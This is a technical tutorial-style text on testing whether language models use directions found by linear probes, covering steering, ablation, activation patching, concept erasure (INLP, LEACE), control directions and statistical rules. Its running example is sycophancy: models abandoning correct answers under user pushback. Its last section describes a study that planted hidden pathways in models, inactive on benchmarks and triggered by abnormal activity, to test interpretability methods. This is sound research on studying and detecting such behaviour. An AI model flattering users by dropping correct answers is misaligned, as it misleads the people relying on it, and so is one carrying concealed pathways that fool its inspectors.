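A direction with a high AUROC is usually one of many. The simplest reason is that the data hardly vary along some directions. Suppose coordinate a separates the classes well, while coordinates c₁ and c₂ are constant across all the examples. The scores a + 10c₁ and a + 10c₂ then rank the examples identically, because each only adds a constant to a. But the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions is 1/101, or about 0.01, so they are almost perpendicular.

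A small training set leaves directions in which the data don't vary at all. With 400 examples in 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 3,697 such directions, all perpendicular to each other. A probe can put any weight on them without changing its training scores, and only regularisation or the training procedure keeps those weights small.

The d-prime of any direction v equals rD, where D is the d-prime of the Fisher discriminant w and r is the within-class correlation between the two directions' scores. The gap between the class means along v is vᵀδ. Since δ = Sw, this gap equals vᵀSw, the within-class covariance of the two scores. Dividing it by the standard deviation of v's score gives r times the standard deviation of the Fisher score, and that standard deviation equals D.

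The angle between the directions doesn't appear in this formula. If D is 5, a direction whose scores correlate at only 0.6 with those of the best direction still has a d-prime of 3 and, assuming normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.983.

Another reason is that the model may encode the class redundantly. Suppose 400 independent coordinates each separate the classes by 0.3 standard deviations. Any 100 of them together give a d-prime of 0.3 × √100 = 3, so splitting the 400 into four groups of 100 gives four perpendicular directions, each with an AUROC of 0.983. If later layers read only one group, a probe trained on another group will find a direction that separates the classes equally well but has no causal role.

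*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probe directions can be unstable in networks trained on puzzles. When the researchers retrained their probes on mazes with different random seeds, several probes reached 77.8% to 84.9% accuracy, but their directions changed from seed to seed. A steering experiment with any one of those directions would provide little evidence about the others.

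It also follows that a reading direction and a steering direction can both work without a small angle between them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied how models respond to questions about made-up entities. One direction detected the fake entities with an AUROC of 1.000 but barely steered the model, and its cosine similarity with a direction that did steer was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. That is low, though well above chance, since random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. The paper warns against using the cosine to predict whether a direction will steer, because many different directions can serve as detectors.

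### What determines the effect of a push

Separation depends on the hidden states the researcher collected, while the effect of pushing a hidden state along the direction depends on how the rest of the network processes it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) splits this effect into three factors, none of which involves the gap between the classes.

One measure of a concept is the total probability the model gives to a set of tokens that express it. For refusal, the set might include "cannot" and "won't". Let pᵢ be the probability that the next token is token i, and let rᵢ be 1 if token i is in the set and 0 otherwise. The concept's total probability, P, is the sum of rᵢpᵢ over all tokens.

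1. A small push along a direction changes the raw score, or logit, of each token. Call the change ℓᵢ. To a first approximation it is proportional to the size of the push.
2. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Its probability changes by about pᵢ(ℓᵢ − m), where m is the average of the ℓᵢ weighted by probability.
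3. Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives the sum of pᵢrᵢ(ℓᵢ − m). This is the covariance between r and ℓ when each token counts in proportion to its probability.
4. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so the change in P is approximately SD(ℓ) × SD(r) × corr(r, ℓ).

Shafran and Geva call SD(ℓ) the capacity of the direction. The capacity is high if the push changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts, regardless of which tokens they are. If no later layer reads the direction, as with b in the toy model, its capacity is zero and the other factors don't matter.

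SD(r) is the concept's responsiveness. Because r is either 0 or 1, this equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have half the probability, 0.1 when they have 1%, and 0.01 when they have 0.01%. A small push therefore does little to promote a concept that is almost impossible or already almost certain in the current context.

The correlation, called the alignment, is positive if the push raises the concept's tokens more than other tokens and negative if it raises them less. A direction that promotes unrelated tokens can have a large effect on the output and still have an alignment of zero.

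For example, suppose a reply to an objection can begin with "Sorry" (probability 0.2), "Yes" (0.5) or "The" (0.3), and only "Sorry" expresses giving up. A push that raises the logit of "Sorry" by 0.1 has a capacity of 0.04, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1. The product is 0.016, close to the true increase of 0.0165 in the probability of "Sorry". A push that raises the logits of both "Sorry" and "Yes" by 0.1 has a slightly higher capacity, 0.046, but an alignment of only 0.33, so the predicted increase falls to 0.006.

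### What Shafran and Geva measured

Shafran and Geva applied this to 50 concepts in four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). They had another model write neutral sentences and sentences that express each concept. They then computed mean differences and trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states.

The capacity to change the output was concentrated in a few directions. At each hidden state, the researchers measured how sensitive the output was to movement in every direction. They then computed the effective number of sensitive directions, using the earlier formula for effective dimensions with sensitivities in place of variances. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or roughly 1% of each model's dimensions. The effective number was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and reached 37 to 97 in late ones. The sensitive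 directions also changed from one context to another.

The mean differences had 90.4% more capacity than random directions, and the probes had 37.6% more, but a random direction is a low standard. In a hypothetical model with 3,600 dimensions that is equally sensitive to 25 of them and insensitive to the rest, a random direction would have about 0.7% of its squared length in those 25 dimensions, and a direction with 90% more capacity would have only about 2.5%. Real sensitivity doesn't drop to zero so abruptly, but most of a typical probe or mean difference probably has little effect on the output.

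To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva looked at which tokens gained probability when they steered the models without badly damaging fluency. About 94.5% of the increase went to tokens that were among the most likely 2.5% before steering. This was equally true of random directions, so the context seems to limit which tokens gain probability. The limit is loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is more than 3,000 tokens.

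In most of the models, the directions calculated to best promote the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the current context, and less than 10% in early layers. No single fixed vector can therefore be close to the best in every context.

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", with a push towards "green". The final position has the highest capacity, but the push has an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at the earlier word has 3.2 times the first-order effect on the probability that the model answers "green". A study that reads and steers only at the last token could miss this larger effect.

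They then steered the models on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases where each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept's probability rose 84% less when only capacity was low and 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

For very small pushes, this result follows from the algebra. The experiment gives evidence that the approximation is still useful for pushes large enough to steer the model. But the approximation can fail when a decision depends on a sharp threshold. In the toy model, the reply depends only on the sign of a, so a tiny push along a changes nothing unless a is already close to zero. The measured capacity of a would therefore be zero in almost every conversation, even though a is the only cause of the behaviour.

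The measure of a concept is also rough. A token counts as expressing the concept if it appears in the training sentences written for that concept and never in the neutral ones. With only 243 sentences of each kind, many incidental words will qualify. It is even harder to list the tokens that express giving up an answer under pushback, since "You're right" can begin a concession or a polite defence. Shafran and Geva can add up the effects over later tokens, but they still need to know which tokens to count.

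### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

If a probe's weights lie mostly in directions that barely affect the output, one remedy is to restrict the probe to directions that affect it more. Shafran and Geva call their version a causal probe. For each concept and layer, they averaged the output's sensitivities over the training examples and kept the 128 most sensitive directions. They then trained a logistic regression probe and, after every step, removed any part of its weights outside the span of those directions.

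They steered with each probe on 16 neutral prompts. Another model graded the text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept, and the steering score combined the two grades. The restricted probes' median score was higher than that of ordinary probes by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, mostly because the text expressed the concept more clearly. But the mean difference, which needs no sensitivity calculation, often did about as well, so there is only a modest practical reason to steer with the restricted probes.

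Median detection accuracy fell by only 3.4 percentage points, from 93.8% to 90.4%, although the error rate rose by about half, from 6.2% to 9.6%. Just 128 directions, under 4% of the hidden state, were enough to reach 90.4%, so most of the information that ordinary probes read elsewhere was also available in the directions to which the output is sensitive.

A "causal probe" shows less than its name suggests, because capacity describes only how the model responds to a push along the direction. Suppose a push of length 1 raises the probability of giving up by 2 percentage points, but ordinary conversations where the model gives up lie only 0.5 further along the direction than the others. If the effect is roughly linear, that difference accounts for only about 1 percentage point. Restricting the probe increases the effect of a push, but a researcher still has to measure how far apart the two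 groups of conversations lie along the direction.

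## Testing whether the model uses the direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state along it while the model runs and check whether the behaviour changes. There are three standard ways to do this. Let h be the hidden state, v the direction (a vector of length one) and s = vᵀh the probe's score.

- Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αv. The score becomes s + α.
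- Ablation subtracts the projection onto the direction: h′ = h − sv. The score becomes 0.
- Interchange replaces the projection with its value from another input, whose score is s*: h′ = h + (s* − s)v. The score becomes s*.

All three leave the rest of the hidden state, the part perpendicular to v, as it was.

Suppose the score is 1 in a conversation where the model keeps its answer and 3 in one where it gives up its answer. Steering the first conversation with α = 5 raises its score to 6, which may be higher than any real conversation produces. If the model then gives up its answer, the steering claim holds, but the push was more than twice the difference between the two conversations. Ablating the second conversation lowers its score to 0. If the model then keeps its answer, the removal claim holds. Interchange sets the first conversation's score to 3, the value from the second conversation.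 If the model then gives up its answer, a difference of ordinary size is enough to change the outcome, as causal use requires.

A score of 0 has no special meaning, and in this example it is below the scores of both conversations. Many researchers therefore replace each score s with the average m over all conversations, using h′ = h − (s − m)v. This removes the differences in score between conversations without changing the average.

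Interchange is also called "activation patching". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the terms as synonyms, but some papers also use "patching" for ablation or steering, so readers may need to check the formula to see which is meant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives two conditions for an interchange along one direction to change the output: the two inputs must have different scores, and movement along the direction must be able to affect the output. In a pushback study, a good pair of inputs has the same question with two wordings of the objection, one that makes the model give in and one that doesn't. The researcher can then swap the scores both ways.

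Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing an interchange result with the effect of copying the whole hidden state from the other input at the same layer and position. Suppose two conversations differ by 4 in the log odds of giving up. Copying the whole state moves the log odds by 3, and copying only the component along v moves them by 1.2. The direction then accounts for 30% of the total difference and 40% of the effect of copying the whole state. By the second calculation, the direction in the sycophancy study by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu accounts for about 37% of the effect carried by its layer.

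A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to roughly the effect of the whole, so if the direction alone raises the log odds by 5 and the whole state raises them by 3, the rest of the state must lower them by about 2. Methods that train a direction to change the output as much as possible tend to find directions like this. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a trained direction moved a small model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so a larger effect than the whole state's isn't stronger evidence that the model uses the direction.

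### Fixing the test in advance

An intervention study involves many choices, including which layer and token positions to change, how strongly to change them, and how to grade the replies. As with the probe, the researcher should make these choices using the training conversations, write them down, and then run the test once on held-out prompts.

The behavioural measure matters most. For pushback, the obvious one is the share of conversations in which the model abandons a correct answer. The log odds between two stored replies are more sensitive, but they can shift without changing any answer. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested steering directions meant to reduce sycophancy on 1,024 new items in three models. One model passed the paper's test on the margin between the two answers, and none passed on accuracy.

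The test set also needs conversations in which the user is right. Luo and colleagues steered two models on 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right, and scored the results in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong, so all four would have looked like successes in a test with only those prompts. In three of them, however, steering also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, which suggests that the direction made the model oppose the user regardless of the facts.

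Qwen3-14B with scored answer choices was the combination that passed both ways. But when three people graded freely written replies, steering made Qwen give the correct fact to a mistaken user only 1.6 percentage points more often, compared with 17.2 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A result on stored answers should therefore be confirmed on replies the model writes itself. If another model grades those replies, the researcher should first check its grades against human ones, because the automatic grader in this study failed that check.

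An intervention at the last prompt token changes only the state from which the reply begins. An intervention that continues through the reply can also change the wording as the model writes, and the model may then concede because it has already started apologising. It therefore makes sense to test the last prompt token first and report any longer intervention separately.

The steering strength has to suit the model, because hidden states have much larger norms in some models than in others. Sadeghi and Becker scale the steering vector by the norm of the hidden state, using h′ = h + a‖h‖v. Sahoo and colleagues tried 15 strengths on five held-out tasks and kept the largest strength that left the text coherent.

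A success rule specifies how large and how certain the effect must be. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether any direction between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference steers better than the mean difference. They picked the best candidate on one held-out set and required it to beat the mean difference by at least 10% on a second, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. For truthfulness, the largest gain was 9.6%, so they counted it as a failure, though without a rule set in advance they could easily have presented it as a success.

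The test also needs enough prompts to detect a small effect. Suppose ablation switches the model from giving up its answer to keeping it in 7.4% of all conversations, and from keeping it to giving it up in 2.6%. The net change is 4.8 percentage points, the same as the effect that Aamir and Bin Adil found for one of their directions. Detecting it at the 5% significance level with 80% probability takes about 340 independent conversations, each run with and without the ablation. A null result from only 50 conversations would be very weak evidence that the ablation has no effect.

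### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Ablating one direction may leave the behaviour class readable along other directions. If the behaviour then stays the same, the model may be using those directions. Erasure methods try to prevent this by removing everything about the class that a linear probe could find.

The first widely used method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, removes the directions in the classifier's weights from every hidden state, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats until the classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT, an early language model, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. The input included the words BERT was predicting, so its accuracy before the removal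 was 94%.

Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that property didn't lower word-prediction accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal.

INLP often has to remove hundreds of directions, because a classifier's weights usually don't point along the mean difference. In the earlier example with coordinates A and B, the Fisher discriminant points almost entirely along B. Removing that direction leaves the gap of 2 in A, where the standard deviation is 10, so the classes are still a fifth of a standard deviation apart and the next classifier can use that difference.

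Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a much simpler condition is enough. Linear classifiers can learn nothing about the class exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. The average score in a class equals the score of the average hidden state, so if the averages coincide, every linear score has the same mean in each class. A classifier trained with logistic regression or any other convex loss then does best by ignoring the hidden state. (If one class is more spread out than the other, a well-placed threshold can still beat chance slightly.)

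Mean projection uses this fact directly. With two classes, it removes the single direction joining their means, which is ordinary ablation along the mean difference. With more classes, it removes one direction per class.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the averages equal, but with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average μ from the hidden state.
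2. Rescale the space so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated.
3. Project onto the directions that correlate with the class.
4. Undo the rescaling and subtract the result from the original hidden state.

With two classes, this reduces to h′ = h − [wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀδ] δ, where δ is the mean difference and w is the Fisher discriminant. The Fisher discriminant measures how much class information the hidden state contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along the mean difference. The class averages differ by δ, and the formula subtracts exactly one δ from that difference, which makes them equal.

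In the example with A and B, with classes of equal size, mean projection moves a typical hidden state by about 9.0 and LEACE moves it by about 1.6. Mean projection removes most of the variation in A, including all the variation that comes from the topic. An orthogonal projection moves each state to the nearest point on a particular surface, but erasure only requires the class averages to be equal, which is possible without moving the states onto that surface. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary ablation coincides with LEACE if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance, but this is far from true of real hidden states.

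### How much damage removal does

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. Each method brought the probe's accuracy close to or below that of guessing the most common label. The table shows the cosine similarity between the edited and original hidden states, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before the edits. The last column gives the result of removing the same number of random directions.

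| Property | Method | Directions removed | Similarity to original | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 0.31 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 0.83 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 0.92 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 0.37 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 0.80 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
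| | LEACE | 45 | 0.95 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 0.80 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 0.91 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 0.89 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, INLP reduced accuracy less than random removal did, so its result does not show whether BERT uses them. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and removing more than 700 directions, even overlapping ones, destroys almost all the information in them. With the other two methods, random removal barely reduced accuracy, so the drop can be attributed to removing the directions that carried the property. LEACE produced a smaller drop than mean projection every time, which suggests that part of the drop from mean projection came from removing other information. The results come from a single run on one model.

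Removing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to the hidden state as an extra vector after the removal, then retrained the output layer. If accuracy returns to normal, losing the label is enough to explain the drop. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran this selectivity test for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87.1% after INLP, 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. The last two exceed the original 94.1% partly because of the retraining. In Elazar and colleagues' study, adding the label to intact hidden states and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

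The test is lenient, since a retrained layer may use the label to make up for the loss of something else. It also doesn't work for behaviour classes. Part of speech is only one of the things that help predict a word, but "the model gives up here" is the outcome itself, so giving that label back would restore the behaviour whatever the removal had destroyed. In a pushback study, interchange is a better follow-up because it changes the same component without retraining anything.

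Removing information at one layer can fail because later layers may recover it from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased part of speech at every layer, starting with the first and fitting each erasure on hidden states already changed by the earlier erasures. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech.

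### Comparing the direction with others

Almost any large enough change to a hidden state affects the output, so an intervention needs comparison directions. The usual control is to push the hidden state equally far along random directions, drawn uniformly from all orientations. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* used this control for a direction that stops a small model from wrapping its JSON output in code formatting. That direction removed the formatting every time, but none of 100 random directions did, nor did any of ten directions built from unrelated pairs of words.

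A random direction is a weak control when the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions, as Shafran and Geva found. It lies almost entirely outside them, so the direction being tested can easily have a larger effect without any particular connection to the behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a similar concentration within a single steering vector. A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect they studied.

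Directions that resemble the model's own activity make a stricter comparison than uniformly random ones. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) took the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states. Pushes along these differences changed the output more than pushes of the same length in uniformly random directions. Differences between two real hidden states from unrelated texts worked about equally well. Neither vector should be the hidden state under test, because subtracting part of a state from itself has a large effect of its own.

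Pushes of equal length can still have side effects of different sizes. Many researchers now match these side effects by choosing a strength for each direction that gives the same average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on neutral text. KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities change. For a small push of length c, it is about ½c²f, where f measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. If f is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another, equal pushes have side effects that differ by a factor of 100, and the second direction needs a push ten times as long to match the first. After matching, a direction can't appear more effective just because it disturbs the output more. But as Sadeghi and Becker point out, two directions that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb the task to different degrees.

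In one experiment, researchers steered three models towards saying "I don't know". On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, steering raised the share of refusals by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Steering along random directions with the same KL divergence raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Steering in any direction can change answers the model is unsure of, so only the difference between the two sets of figures reflects the effect of the "I don't know" direction.

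Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along the average difference between paired non-sycophantic and sycophantic examples, which shifted the logit margin by 4.23 on average. They compared this direction with three kinds of control at a matched KL divergence, using 320 directions of each kind. One kind consists of random mixtures of the eight directions in which the hidden states vary most. Another averages the same paired differences after randomly flipping the sign of each.

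| Control | Effect that 95% of directions stay below | Directions that beat the real one | Typical cosine with the real one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | ±0.01 |
| Mixtures of the top eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | ±0.34 |
| Randomly flipped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | ±0.58 |

Even the uniformly random directions averaged 26.5% of the real direction's effect. Directions from the flipped pairs came close to matching it, and the real direction did not beat them by the rule Luo and colleagues had set in advance. This result is hard to interpret because all four directions that had a larger effect also had a cosine above 0.80 with the real one. If the paired differences mostly point along one line, flipping their signs at random gives a vector along the same line, pointing one way or the other. Collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because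 the component along the line and the whole vector shrink together, so the angle stays about the same.

Researchers who use this control should report the cosines too. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real direction had 73% of its effect, so beating uniformly random directions doesn't show that one direction is special.

A direction that failed the held-out check is another good comparison. It comes from the same model, layer and procedure, but its separation disappeared on new conversations. If ablating it changes the behaviour as much as ablating the validated direction, the effect probably comes from how both were built. Ablating directions for unrelated concepts, such as formality or topic, tests whether any meaningful change to the conversation would have had the same effect.

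### Sign, strength and positive controls

If adding a steering direction makes the model give up more often, subtracting it should make the model give up less often. If both raise the rate, steering is probably just disrupting the model. Luo and colleagues found shifts of +4.23 and −3.90 in their main experiment. On new data, a direction in Gemma-3-27B lowered the score whether it was added or subtracted. If only subtraction had been tested, the direction would have appeared to work as intended.

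Comparing with no steering can give lopsided results if pushing the model in any direction adds a shift of the same sign. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction lowered a measure of social content in the model's output by 6.58 percentage points. Relative to that direction, the probe's direction shifted the measure by +23.70 and −17.78 points. Relative to no steering, the shifts were about +17 and −24, so the choice of baseline determines whether the increase or the decrease looks larger. The random baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only one direction.

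Testing the direction at several strengths is better than testing it at one. In the code-formatting experiment, the direction had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and worked every time above 3.5, so a test only at 2 would have missed the effect. If the expected effect grows smoothly with strength, it is also harder to explain as an accident than a single favourable result. But an effect that appears only at strengths that make the text incoherent is poor evidence of anything specific.

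A null result needs a positive control, an intervention that should work if the test can detect an effect. For interchange, the natural control is to copy the whole hidden state at the same position. If that doesn't change the reply either, the decision doesn't pass through that position, and no direction there could have changed the reply. For steering, the control can be a direction with a known effect. Luo and colleagues used one that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed all their tests in two models. They also recommend adding directions with a known similarity to the real one, to find out how weak an effect the test can detect.

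### Ability and output format

Steering can make a model give wrong answers by damaging its memory or its fluency. In a pushback experiment, the simplest check is to apply the same intervention to the same questions without the user's objection. If the model now gets them wrong, the intervention has damaged its recall, and the extra wrong answers under pushback aren't evidence that it yielded to the user. Accuracy on unrelated questions and the KL divergence on neutral text give a broader measure of the damage.

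The output format can also mislead. Gao and colleagues built steering directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for taboo behaviour, B for normal and C for expected. With those letters, steering raised the intended answer over its alternative by 4.63 on their log-likelihood scale. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The effect on the original letters was still 3.00, but the effect on the intended meanings was −0.33, so the directions mostly favoured particular letters. Steering followed the meaning more closely on a different dataset, so each case has to be checked. A pushback study that scores a choice between A and B should swap the letters in half of its prompts.

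### How many random directions

If k of N random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). If the chosen direction were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(N + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2016) explain in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* that using k/N instead understates the p-value by about 1/N and can give zero, which is not a valid p-value.

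With 20 random directions, as in the reasoning study by Sahoo and colleagues, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. More prompts would measure each direction's effect more precisely, but only more directions can lower this minimum. With 99 directions, the minimum is 0.01, and p stays at or below 0.05 even if four of them have a larger effect than the chosen direction.

Using several kinds of control or a stricter threshold raises the number of control directions needed. Luo and colleagues started with 100 directions of each of three kinds and a threshold of 0.01. After correction for three comparisons, the lowest possible p-value was 3/101, or 0.030, so no result could have passed. With 320 directions of each kind, the lowest possible p-value was 3/321, or 0.009, which is below the threshold.

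A small p-value is evidence only that the chosen direction does better than the kind of direction it was compared with. The chosen direction could beat 10,000 uniformly random directions and still do no better than the flipped pairs.

### Reading the results together

The table lists the main patterns of results and the conclusion each one permits. Controls are clean if the comparison directions have a clearly smaller effect, the positive control works, and changes in the model's general ability or output format don't explain the result.

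| Separates | Steers | Ablation matters | Interchange works | Controls clean | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes | The direction is a detector. There is no sign that the model uses it at this layer, and any effect is smaller than the test could detect. |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | The direction is a detector and a way to control the model. The behaviour normally depends on something else, or on a backup. |
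| Yes | No | Yes | Not run | Yes | The behaviour depends on this component, but adding more of it isn't enough to produce the behaviour. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Not run | Yes | The steering and removal claims hold. Whether ordinary differences along the direction matter is still open. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary differences along the direction help to produce the behaviour. The interchange effect, as a share of the whole state's, indicates how much. |
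| No | Yes | No | No | Yes | The direction can control the model but doesn't explain why these conversations turned out differently. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Any | No, other directions do as much | Any change of this size affects the behaviour. The result says nothing specific about the direction. |
| Yes | No | No | No | No, the positive control fails | The test couldn't have detected an effect, so only the separation claim stands. |

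## How an intervention test can give the wrong answer

An intervention test gives a false positive when the behaviour changes even though the model doesn't normally use the direction to produce it. It gives a false negative when the behaviour stays the same even though the model does use the direction.

### Pushes outside the normal range

A steering push can raise a score above anything found in real conversations and activate neurons that are normally silent. An intervention that keeps the score within its normal range can also activate such neurons, because the combination of values may still be abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) illustrates this with hidden states that fill a disc of radius 1. If an interchange takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the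 disc although each coordinate has an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models, including patching along a mean difference. In every case, the edited states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed from each other.

An abnormal state doesn't always invalidate the test. Grant and colleagues call the abnormal part harmless if later layers don't use it, so that it can't affect the reply. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, because the model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses.

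### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that an interchange between two ordinary inputs can activate a normally inactive pathway. Suppose one component of a model has two coordinates, x and y, and only y affects later layers. The component's state is (−1, 0) in a conversation where the model keeps its answer and (1, 0) in one where it gives up, but another part of the network makes that decision. So x predicts the outcome without affecting it. The other coordinate, y, is always 0, but raising it to 1 would make the model give up.

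Now take the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) and patch from the second conversation into the first:

1. The scores along v are −0.71 and 0.71, a difference of 1.41.
2. The interchange adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1).
3. The state moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).
4. Since y is now 1, the model gives up.

Patching x alone has no effect because later layers don't depend on it, and patching y alone has no effect because y is 0 in both conversations. Patching along the diagonal does have an effect, because it turns the difference in x into a change in y. Copying the component's whole state sets (x, y) to (1, 0), which has no effect either. It is therefore a warning sign when patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole component.

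Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it had to predict "Mary". The researchers trained one direction in the feed-forward component of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Each direction was meant to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places, which should make it favour "John". The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's log odds for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers the correct name on average.

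| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward component | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward component has 3,072 internal numbers but outputs only 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output, and coordinates like x can lie in those dimensions. Every direction in the residual stream affected at least one later layer, so for that column the researchers kept the part that could affect three attention heads known to copy the name. They recommend testing directions in the residual stream, which receives every update at a given position.

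### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed this way of training directions, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test in the table's second row can also reject a genuine direction. Their example is a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides agree that the third number carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the part that affects the output gives an output of 1.8, which is 20% of that change.

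That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which in effect rescales it to length one, and the output is then 5. Their test therefore passes the genuine direction, but it also passes the illusory one, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors reduce to it. The test can't distinguish them in this network, though it may still be informative in GPT-2, where the component's output has 768 dimensions.

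Wu and colleagues also question the measure of success, because it would count a drop in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. However, GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, so its 46.7% reduction was a substantial shift. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the signal and that three shifts of that size would change the prediction.

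A second experiment, on factual recall, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the diagonal direction is a real feature of the network's geometry, as Wu and colleagues believe. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the small network's coordinates makes the diagonal look like the genuine direction, so calling it illusory assumes that components such as feed-forward layers are the right units of explanation. But they also found an even stronger direction after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones, which supports their view because the effect can't depend on anything the feed-forward layer had learned. Under either interpretation, the interchange isn't evidence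 of causal use. In the two-coordinate example, the conversations ordinarily differ by (2, 0), and later layers don't use that difference.

### Planting a pathway to test the tests

Nobody knows which successful interventions on an ordinary model worked through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but switched on when an intervention pushed later activity beyond its normal range. A successful intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism if it stopped working once the researchers disabled the pathways.

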